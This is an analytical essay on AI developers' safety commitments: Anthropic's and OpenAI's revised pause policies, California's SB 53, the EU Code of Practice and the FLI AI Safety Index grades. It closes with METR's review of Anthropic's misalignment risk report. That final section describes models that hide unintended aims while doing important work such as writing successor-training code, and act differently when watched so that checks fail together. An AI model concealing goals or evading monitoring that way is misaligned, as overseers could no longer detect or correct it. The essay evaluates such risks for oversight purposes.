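The strongest action a threshold can trigger is a pause. The Future of Life Institute claims in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) that four leading developers have "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and Axios noted that several of its reviewers share its worries, so the claim is worth checking against what the companies wrote.

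Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

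Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In one, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that catastrophic risk is contained, while Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Neither situation is likely in a close race, because a company rarely has clear evidence of what its rivals are about to build.

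Some of Anthropic's firm commitments remain. It still promises to keep its existing protections against its models helping with known biological and chemical weapons, whatever other companies do. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other cases, and in the July version it promises to "strongly consider" pausing. That promise may be sincere, but Anthropic could keep it and still release almost any model.

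In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. The tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models had come out.
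- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet. It rejected this as against the spirit of the policy and, to its credit, openly announced its retreat from the promise.

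The policy also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Suppose two developers each add a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, for a total of about 2%. If one stops, the total falls to about 1%, unless its absence makes the other more dangerous. The argument works only if this added danger is greater than the 1% removed. It might be, since a company that falls behind may lose its influence on safety research and on the law. But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody stops and the total stays at about 2%.

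Anthropic had made smaller changes earlier. In May 2025, when it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves those safeguards had to stop. It reasoned that the danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the model's restrictions, which a few dishonest employees would not much affect. It recorded the change in a public log that covers every version of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

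OpenAI's case is more mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that under the framework OpenAI rewrote in April 2025, the company would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, having earlier ruled out anything above "medium". The change is smaller than it sounds because OpenAI used to grade a model's risk after safeguards and now grades its abilities before them, so a capable model with good safeguards could pass under either framework.

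The new clause about rivals weakens OpenAI's commitments. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the facts, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. However, OpenAI kept the rule about halting development at the Critical level, and it held back some of its work on Astra.

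The index reports the same finding for Google DeepMind and Meta, with less detail to distinguish them. It recommends by name that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse course on pausing, but does not recommend this for OpenAI or Meta. "Weakened or voided" therefore covers a range of changes, of which Anthropic's is the best documented.

Companies have since become more willing to pause together. The index reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. They didn't specify what would trigger a pause or who would judge. On 30 November OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI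 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal would require developers to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Both positions fit the companies' claim that they can't stop alone, but neither gives buyers anything to rely on yet.

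### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The law does not set any thresholds, and it does not forbid companies from loosening their own.

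Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, at or before release, that includes basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state separate, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious incidents.

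Developers may withhold details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, with the same $1 million maximum fine as for a false statement.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with the California law, on 19 December 2025. The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, is separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. OpenAI also published a separate framework, the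 Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that this document sets out the relevant parts of its approach publicly for both California and the EU, while its older Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law.

Each company now has two documents, and a buyer may be reading the wrong one. The better-known policy contains the language about pausing, but the compliance framework is the safer guide to what the Attorney General could enforce. However, a false statement about catastrophic risk in either document could break the law. A bank that wants to rely on a particular promise should check which document contains it, and could ask the developer to repeat it in the contract.

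The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to pausing at a score of 80% can break the law by releasing a model that scores 81%, so a vaguer commitment, such as one to a "holistic assessment", carries much less legal risk.

New York and Illinois have followed California with similar frameworks, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act allows larger fines, of up to $3 million, for repeat violations. These laws make it harder for developers to avoid publication, but a developer can often meet several of them with similar documents, so three laws are unlikely to give buyers three times as much information as one.

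### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Providers can choose whether to sign it, but they must comply with the Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies.

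The Code's safety and security chapter comes closer than SB 53 to a rule about thresholds. A company that signs must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error, and may go ahead only if it is.

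METR (2025) published an example framework that developers can fill in, based mainly on this chapter. It has headings for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and for estimating when the company's models will reach higher tiers. For a model like Astra, that estimate would require defining a level above Critical.

The Code has also made OpenAI address a subject it had dropped. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a heading for harmful manipulation. The EU required the company to cover the subject but did not set a limit on how much manipulation is acceptable.

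Before a model goes on sale, the company normally has to give the AI Office a full report on it, covering the tests, the safeguards, and the reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The office also receives the full safety framework. The public gets only summaries of both, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

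The Code normally requires outside evaluation, which makes it stricter than SB 53. A company can skip this step if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also go ahead if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could matter a good deal because few organizations can do this work.

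Since August the Commission has also been able to fine a provider that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for one violation in California. By early December the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short to judge how it will use them. The Future of Life Institute observed that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines neared, but it complained that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release.

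### What a buyer can read under each

| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Full version to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Report on a new model | Public at or before release, with summaries of risk assessments | Full version to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Outside evaluation | Not required; the company must disclose how far it took place | Required, with two exceptions |
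| Full evidence | The company keeps it | The AI Office can demand it |

California's law probably gives buyers more to read, while the European regulator knows more. A bank in Frankfurt can read the documents published for California, and a bank in San Francisco may benefit if the AI Office makes a developer fix something. But neither bank will find out what the office read or whether it had doubts that were settled in private. The office has not necessarily approved a model that is on the European market, because the Code requires the developer to submit a report but not to wait for an answer.

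### The argument over "trust but verify"

In November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, defended California's "trust but verify" approach and offered advice on carrying it out. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 avoids this dilemma by first producing evidence that governments can use to write better rules.

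The record of the voluntary thresholds supports part of this. Anthropic rewrote its definition of automated research twice in five months, and Astra got full marks on a test meant to measure that capability. If legislators had written either the definition or the test into law, they would already have had to amend the law.

The main criticism is that developers still write the standard by which the law judges them. ARI argues that SB 53 also provides no systematic way to check whether they meet it, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Better checking would help, but it would only confirm that a company had kept its own promises. In 2026, an auditor could have found Anthropic fully compliant with its own policy both before and after the company gave up its commitment to pause.

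Regulators, like developers, can write flexible standards, and they can usually revise them faster than a legislature can. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General make rules on the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final version only has a state department recommend changes for the legislature to make. This suggests that California gave up some of the flexibility that the law's defenders praise.

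The Carnegie report's defence also comes from people close to the policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, co-led the group that proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. One of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. The report discloses both moves and states that they came after the work. It calls SB 53 a first step and urges California to build its capacity to evaluate models.

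Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. This goes further than SB 53 and the Code of Practice, which both leave the decision about acceptable risk before release to the company that wants to sell the model.

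## Letter grades in the AI Safety Index

California and the European Union mostly hold developers to standards that the developers wrote. The Future of Life Institute instead grades developers from A+ to F against its own standards in the AI Safety Index, which it publishes twice a year. The institute can't make a company do anything, but a letter grade is much quicker to read than a 200-page model card, and it may be all that some buyers ever learn about a developer's safety practices.

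### How the institute arrives at a grade

The July 2026 edition covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It has 37 indicators in six domains. These are the domains, with the letters for the four companies that scored highest overall:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
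|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities; outside testing before release | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks; privacy; serious incidents; military use | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable thresholds; who is responsible for risk | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ | D+ | D | F |
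| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure; protection for whistleblowers | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | 10 | Incident reporting; voluntary commitments; stance on regulation | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from the companies' own publications, such as model cards and safety frameworks. The staff added news reports, results on outside benchmarks, and answers to a 35-question survey they emailed to the companies in April.

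Six of the seven reviewers are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company one letter per domain. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so in principle all nine companies could have earned an A. Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. Under information sharing, for example, one might give the most weight to incident reports and another to whether the company supports regulation.

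The institute then converts the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale. An A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero; a plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, so the four indicators on existential safety together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

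### The results, and who answered the survey

The Future of Life Institute published its previous edition in December 2025, which allows a comparison for every company except Mistral. The fifth column of the table, which is not part of the index, gives the letter each company would have received if the institute rounded scores to the nearest grade instead of down.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Published grade | Nearest grade | Answered the survey |
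|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. Perhaps more careful companies are more willing to answer questions, but answering probably also helps a company's grade, because it gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack and because taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators under information sharing.

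If a reviewer weighed those ten indicators equally, full marks instead of none on one of them would add 0.4 to the domain score and roughly 0.07 to the overall score. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, scored 0.65 overall. A D- starts at 0.7, so xAI might have avoided an F just by replying to this one. But its score had fallen by much more than 0.07 since December, so its failure to reply can't explain most of the drop.

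### How small differences change a letter

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind's score dropped by 0.07, but its grade stayed at C. The institute's report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C on the scorecard but as a C+ in the text of the results.

A single reviewer's grade could have put OpenAI back at 2.31. If five reviewers graded OpenAI in a domain and one had given it a B instead of a C, the domain average would have risen by 0.2 and the overall score by 0.03. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed about OpenAI. It could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

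Some of the headlines also depended on the rounding rule. News reports said that no company had done better than a C+ and that three had failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If grades had been rounded to the nearest one, Anthropic would have had a B- and only Mistral would have failed. Rounding down is a normal way to grade, and no company comes near an A under either rule. But a buyer that excludes every supplier with an F would exclude xAI and DeepSeek because the index rounds down.

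The overall letter can also hide changes that matter more than the letter itself. Between the two editions, OpenAI went down in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and up in current harms and existential safety. These changes almost cancelled out. (The institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain, so the two editions aren't strictly comparable.)

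Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition in which a reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine, with clear definitions and a named officer responsible for it. Both judgments can be right, because a more thorough document can contain a weaker promise. However, a reader who looked only at the grades would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

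### What the institute can check

Companies decide what to disclose, and the institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It also says it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes.

The index is only a partial outside check. Outsiders choose the standard and judge the companies, but the companies supply most of the evidence. Suppose a developer states in its model card that outside testers had two weeks with a model, when they actually had three days. The reviewers would probably credit it with two weeks unless a tester or journalist had reported otherwise. Anthropic's C+ is a judgment of what the company has disclosed and what others have found out about it, not an audit.

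The current harms domain draws some firmer evidence from safety benchmarks by Stanford, the Center for AI Safety and others, which measure how the models themselves behave. Reviewers were cautious about these too. They described passing them as clearing "basic functionality" and pointed out that companies with strong scores had still been involved in serious incidents. Some important practices leave almost no public evidence. For example, the institute couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

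### A campaigner as examiner

The Future of Life Institute has strong views about the companies it grades. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in training large AI models, which 30,000 people signed, according to TIME. On its home page, it describes its work as "Fighting for a human future" and invites visitors to take action. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, one of the reviewers who share its worries, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement the institute published with the index.

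None of this shows that the grades are unfair. *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025) reports that Elon Musk supported the institute in its early years, and his company xAI still got an F. People who know a lot about a danger often worry about it, so a panel with no worried experts might be strange. It is more useful to ask where the institute's views could affect the calculation of the grades, and by how much.

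One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could reasonably reject the statement and still test its models well. But the indicator is one of ten in its domain, so with equal weights it could change the overall score by about 0.07 at most, the same as the survey.

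The existential safety domain matters much more. It makes up a sixth of the grade and is the industry's worst domain, with six of the nine companies getting an F. The institute says the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover existential safety strategy, but it included the domain because prominent researchers consider such planning urgent. A buyer who disagrees, or who is only choosing a tool for next year, might want to leave the domain out of the grade.

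As a first estimate, Anthropic's published letter grades in the other five domains average 2.80 (2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3). The same calculation gives 2.26 for OpenAI and 2.14 for Google DeepMind. These estimates are too low because each letter grade was rounded down. Across all six domains, the letter grades average 2.55 for Anthropic, 2.10 for OpenAI and 1.95 for Google DeepMind, while the published scores are 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01.

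The published scores allow a better estimate of Anthropic's average outside existential safety. Its overall score of 2.66 is an average across six domains, so its domain scores total 15.96. Its D+ in existential safety represents a score between 1.3 and 1.7. Subtracting that score from the total and dividing by five gives an average between 2.85 and 2.93 for the other domains.

| Company | Published score | Without existential safety, from letters | Without existential safety, from published score | Resulting grade |
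|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.80 | 2.85–2.93 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.26 | 2.40–2.48 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.14 | 2.15–2.21 | C |

The domain that best reflects the institute's own concerns lowers Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades by one step each and leaves Google DeepMind's unchanged, but the order of the three companies stays the same. A sceptic can reject the institute's views on superintelligence and still see that its reviewers rate the best companies as mediocre.

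### The argument against a single letter

Companies have mostly responded to the index in general terms. Google DeepMind told IEEE Spectrum in December 2024 that the first edition did not capture all of its approach to safety. Its spokesperson made much the same point to TIME in 2025 and added that recent reports had left out some industry benchmarks. OpenAI told Kachwala that it shares its frameworks and evaluations and tests its models "rigorously". xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". None of these replies disputed a particular grade.

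Mistral told Axios that the index's approach penalizes open-source efforts like its own. It also argued that open models under independent scrutiny are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else. In the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024), John McDermid, who directs the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, found the first edition's low grades unsurprising. But he argued that a model in an online tool and a model that controls a machine need quite different assessments, and that the science of evaluation still needs strengthening.

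Taken together, these points make up an argument that none of the critics sets out in full:

1. Safety has several dimensions.
2. The dimensions share no common scale.
3. How much each one matters depends on how the customer uses the model.
4. The evidence is better for some dimensions than for others.
5. Therefore a single letter misleads.

The index supports the first premise. Alibaba Cloud got a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment, so its models did tolerably on benchmarks, but reviewers found almost no evidence that the company looks for dangerous abilities.

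Averaging the grades treats a one-letter difference as equally important in every category, so a company could make up for worse risk testing with better protection for whistleblowers. It isn't clear why one should offset the other equally, or at all. Comparing companies from different countries is also hard. Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary commitments, partly because they work under binding rules on matters such as security assessments. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law for this reason, and admitted that a fair comparison was difficult.

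McDermid gives a good example for the third premise. Engineers can let a language model fly a drone and add a separate, conventional control that keeps the drone out of no-fly zones whatever the model does. Much of the drone's safety then comes from a part the AI developer didn't build, so the developer's grade can't reflect it. Conversely, a bank could buy from the highest-scoring company and still use the model unsafely, for example by letting it send replies to customers without anyone reading them.

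An F in the AI Safety Index can mean two very different things. xAI got one for current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Mistral got one for governance, where some reviewers found "not much to evaluate". A buyer might reject a supplier over the first kind of F, but the second is mainly a reason to ask the supplier questions.

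The premises are sound, then, but nearly all of them are objections to combining the results into one grade, not to outsiders assessing developers. The institute also publishes the six domain grades and the evidence for each indicator, so a buyer can ignore the overall letter and use the rest. Google DeepMind's reply is weaker still. If a grade misses some of a company's safety work because the company hasn't disclosed it, the company can usually fix that by disclosing the work, apart from a few details it has to keep secret.

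Going by the letter grades, no choice of domain weights could reverse the order of the top four companies. Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. Before rounding, however, OpenAI was slightly ahead of Anthropic in risk assessment. Further down the ranking, the weights matter a lot. Meta is well above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but for current harms it got a D- and they each got a C-. A bank that cared mainly about current harms would rank these three companies differently.

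### What happened when other industries got grades

Los Angeles County began grading restaurants in January 1998, two months after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but now each visit produced a card with a letter grade for the restaurant's window. Cities in the county could require restaurants to display the card, and most soon did.

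*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported three effects of restaurant hygiene grade cards. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Customers began to respond to hygiene, and restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas scores had made no difference to revenue before the cards. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

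The hospital figures were important because scores might have improved only because inspectors became more lenient. The figures also made the study famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after it came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

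Ho and colleagues found that the evidence did not support Jin and Leslie's conclusion that restaurant grades reduced illness. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. If illness fell by 30% in the county with grades and by 10% elsewhere, they would attribute the difference to the grades. This is valid only if illness would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both places. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that Southern California had a very large salmonella outbreak shortly before the grades were introduced. Illness in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994. When they applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, they found almost the same "effect". When they also corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the estimated effect of the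 grades disappeared.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion, maintaining that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. Their own checks showed a clear fall only relative to central and northern California. The fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, which is the comparison that matters most if the outbreak was regional.

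Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so there is still reason to think that grades changed where people ate. It is much less certain that they made anyone healthier, and without the illness result it is harder to rule out that inspectors just became more generous. For AI, this suggests that customers might well respond to grades, and that companies might then get better grades without their models necessarily becoming safer.

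The restaurant inspectors also had a big advantage over the institute because they went into the kitchens, about twice a year and usually without warning. The institute's reviewers read what AI developers publish about themselves, along with news coverage and some test results on the developers' models.

Ho and colleagues also summarize research on other report cards, with mixed results. Ratings of nursing homes led patients to choose better homes, but the effect was "minimal". School grades affected house prices at first, but mattered less as people saw how erratically the grades changed. Report cards on heart surgery did harm overall because of how hospitals selected their patients, since surgeons can lower their patients' death rate by turning away the sickest people.

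The Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Several of these, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, would be real improvements if the company carried them out sincerely. But reviewers found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their whistleblowing policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well while the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticizing Meta.

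Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies are perhaps the closest parallel to the Index's letter grades, because they also reduce a lot of company disclosures to one grade. *Aggregate Confusion* (Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters. The correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. An investor could therefore get quite a different view of a company by picking a different rater.

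Berg and colleagues also worked out why the raters disagreed. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, because raters looked at the same topic and reached different results. Scope accounted for another 38%, because some raters covered topics that others left out. Only 6% came from the weights they gave to different topics. They also found that a rater with a good opinion of a company overall tended to score it well on individual topics.

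If AI ratings behave in the same way, the usual complaint about a single letter concerns the smaller problem. Even if the institute published exact weights for all 37 indicators, another group could still disagree with it about how good a company's risk testing is. More access to the evidence would do more to settle that disagreement than a better formula would. A second index would also help if it were independent. The risk management group SaferAI publishes its own ratings of safety frameworks, but the institute borrows SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

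### What followed, and what a bank could use

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Tegmark is not a neutral source, but the companies do seem to take the survey more seriously than they did at first. TIME reported that the first edition, in 2024, gave Meta an F and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+ each, and all three have since improved. The index may have contributed, but new laws were approaching in California, New York and Europe over the same period, and companies had to write fuller safety frameworks for those anyway.

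The overall grade is not much help to a bank choosing a model to draft replies to complaints. It rates a company, not a model, and none of the 37 indicators measures how well a model handles complaints. Scorecards that test models directly come closer to measuring this. The index's evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the company held back some of its work on Astra.

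The material behind the grades, especially the survey, is more useful than the grades themselves. In 2026 the institute asked companies about their financial and other ties to the outsiders who test their models, ties that evaluation reports have rarely disclosed. It reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, offered evaluators payment. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A buyer would have trouble finding either fact in a model card.

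Buyers can also turn the reviewers' criticisms into questions for a supplier. For example, the reviewers could not work out which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. A bank about to sign a large contract with Google can ask, and it has a better chance than the institute of getting an answer.

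## An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

The AI Safety Index reviewers worked mostly from what companies publish, but the evaluation group METR has read some of what Anthropic doesn't publish. In August 2026, Anthropic published a long report on the risks from its models. In October, three METR researchers assessed one section of it, using the company's internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

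### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that explains the reasoning, the report deals with three dangers: misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. In a bad case, it might hide those aims while doing important work, such as writing the code that trains its successor.

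The report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026. The misalignment section focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. Model 2 seems to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

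Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. In simplified form:

1. The models are unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed.
2. The faults Anthropic already knows about would cause little harm on average.
3. A severe hidden fault that affects everything a model does is very unlikely.
4. Hidden faults that appear only in certain situations would cause little harm on average.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known faults, or from hidden ones that appear only in certain situations.
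6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from a hidden fault that affects everything.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds a fault into a model is low.

Under Claim 6, Anthropic would have only mild confidence in its own safeguards if a model were thoroughly untrustworthy and hid it well. The low rating therefore depends heavily on such a model being very unlikely, or too weak to do much harm unnoticed.

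Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence that a hidden fault of this sort is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, a review of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. It thinks two of the four make such a fault only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks would each miss a hidden fault one time in five. Both will miss it one time in 25 if they fail for unrelated reasons, but one time in five if they always fail together, in which case the second check adds nothing. Experience with earlier models and tests of the new ones could fail together, because both depend partly on how models behave when people are watching.

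The public report also has a list of limitations, a long appendix on how Anthropic monitors its internal use of the models, and Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude might well spot errors in the argument, but its opinion can't settle whether it is trustworthy.

### What METR saw and who could edit the review

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. They did not inspect the underlying logs or rerun any tests.

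The October review covered more powerful models than METR's earlier reviews, with less evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, its own internal review, written answers and interviews with staff. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it received the full text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

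Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or stop METR from publishing it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, but says it did not change any of its conclusions.

This reflects well on Anthropic, since the review was critical. But a veto can mislead readers even when a company doesn't use it, because they see only the reviews the company allowed. If a developer commissioned three reviews and blocked the harshest, readers of the other two would get too favourable an impression and might never learn of the third. There was also little pressure from inside the company for an outside review. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose its directors, could have asked for one but had not done so as of August.

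### What METR concluded

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July. But it reached this view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

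A reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the case for it. Similarly, a doctor can think a patient's test was poor but still agree that the patient probably doesn't have a certain disease, because the disease is rare and the patient looks well.

An invented example shows how much the quality of the method matters. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is worse than "low". A good method might wrongly give a "low" rating in 5% of dangerous cases and rightly give one in 90% of safe cases. After a "low" rating from that method, the reader should put the chance of danger at about 1%. If a weaker method gave a "low" rating in 60% of dangerous cases and the same 90% of safe ones, its "low" rating should only reduce the reader's estimate to about 14%.

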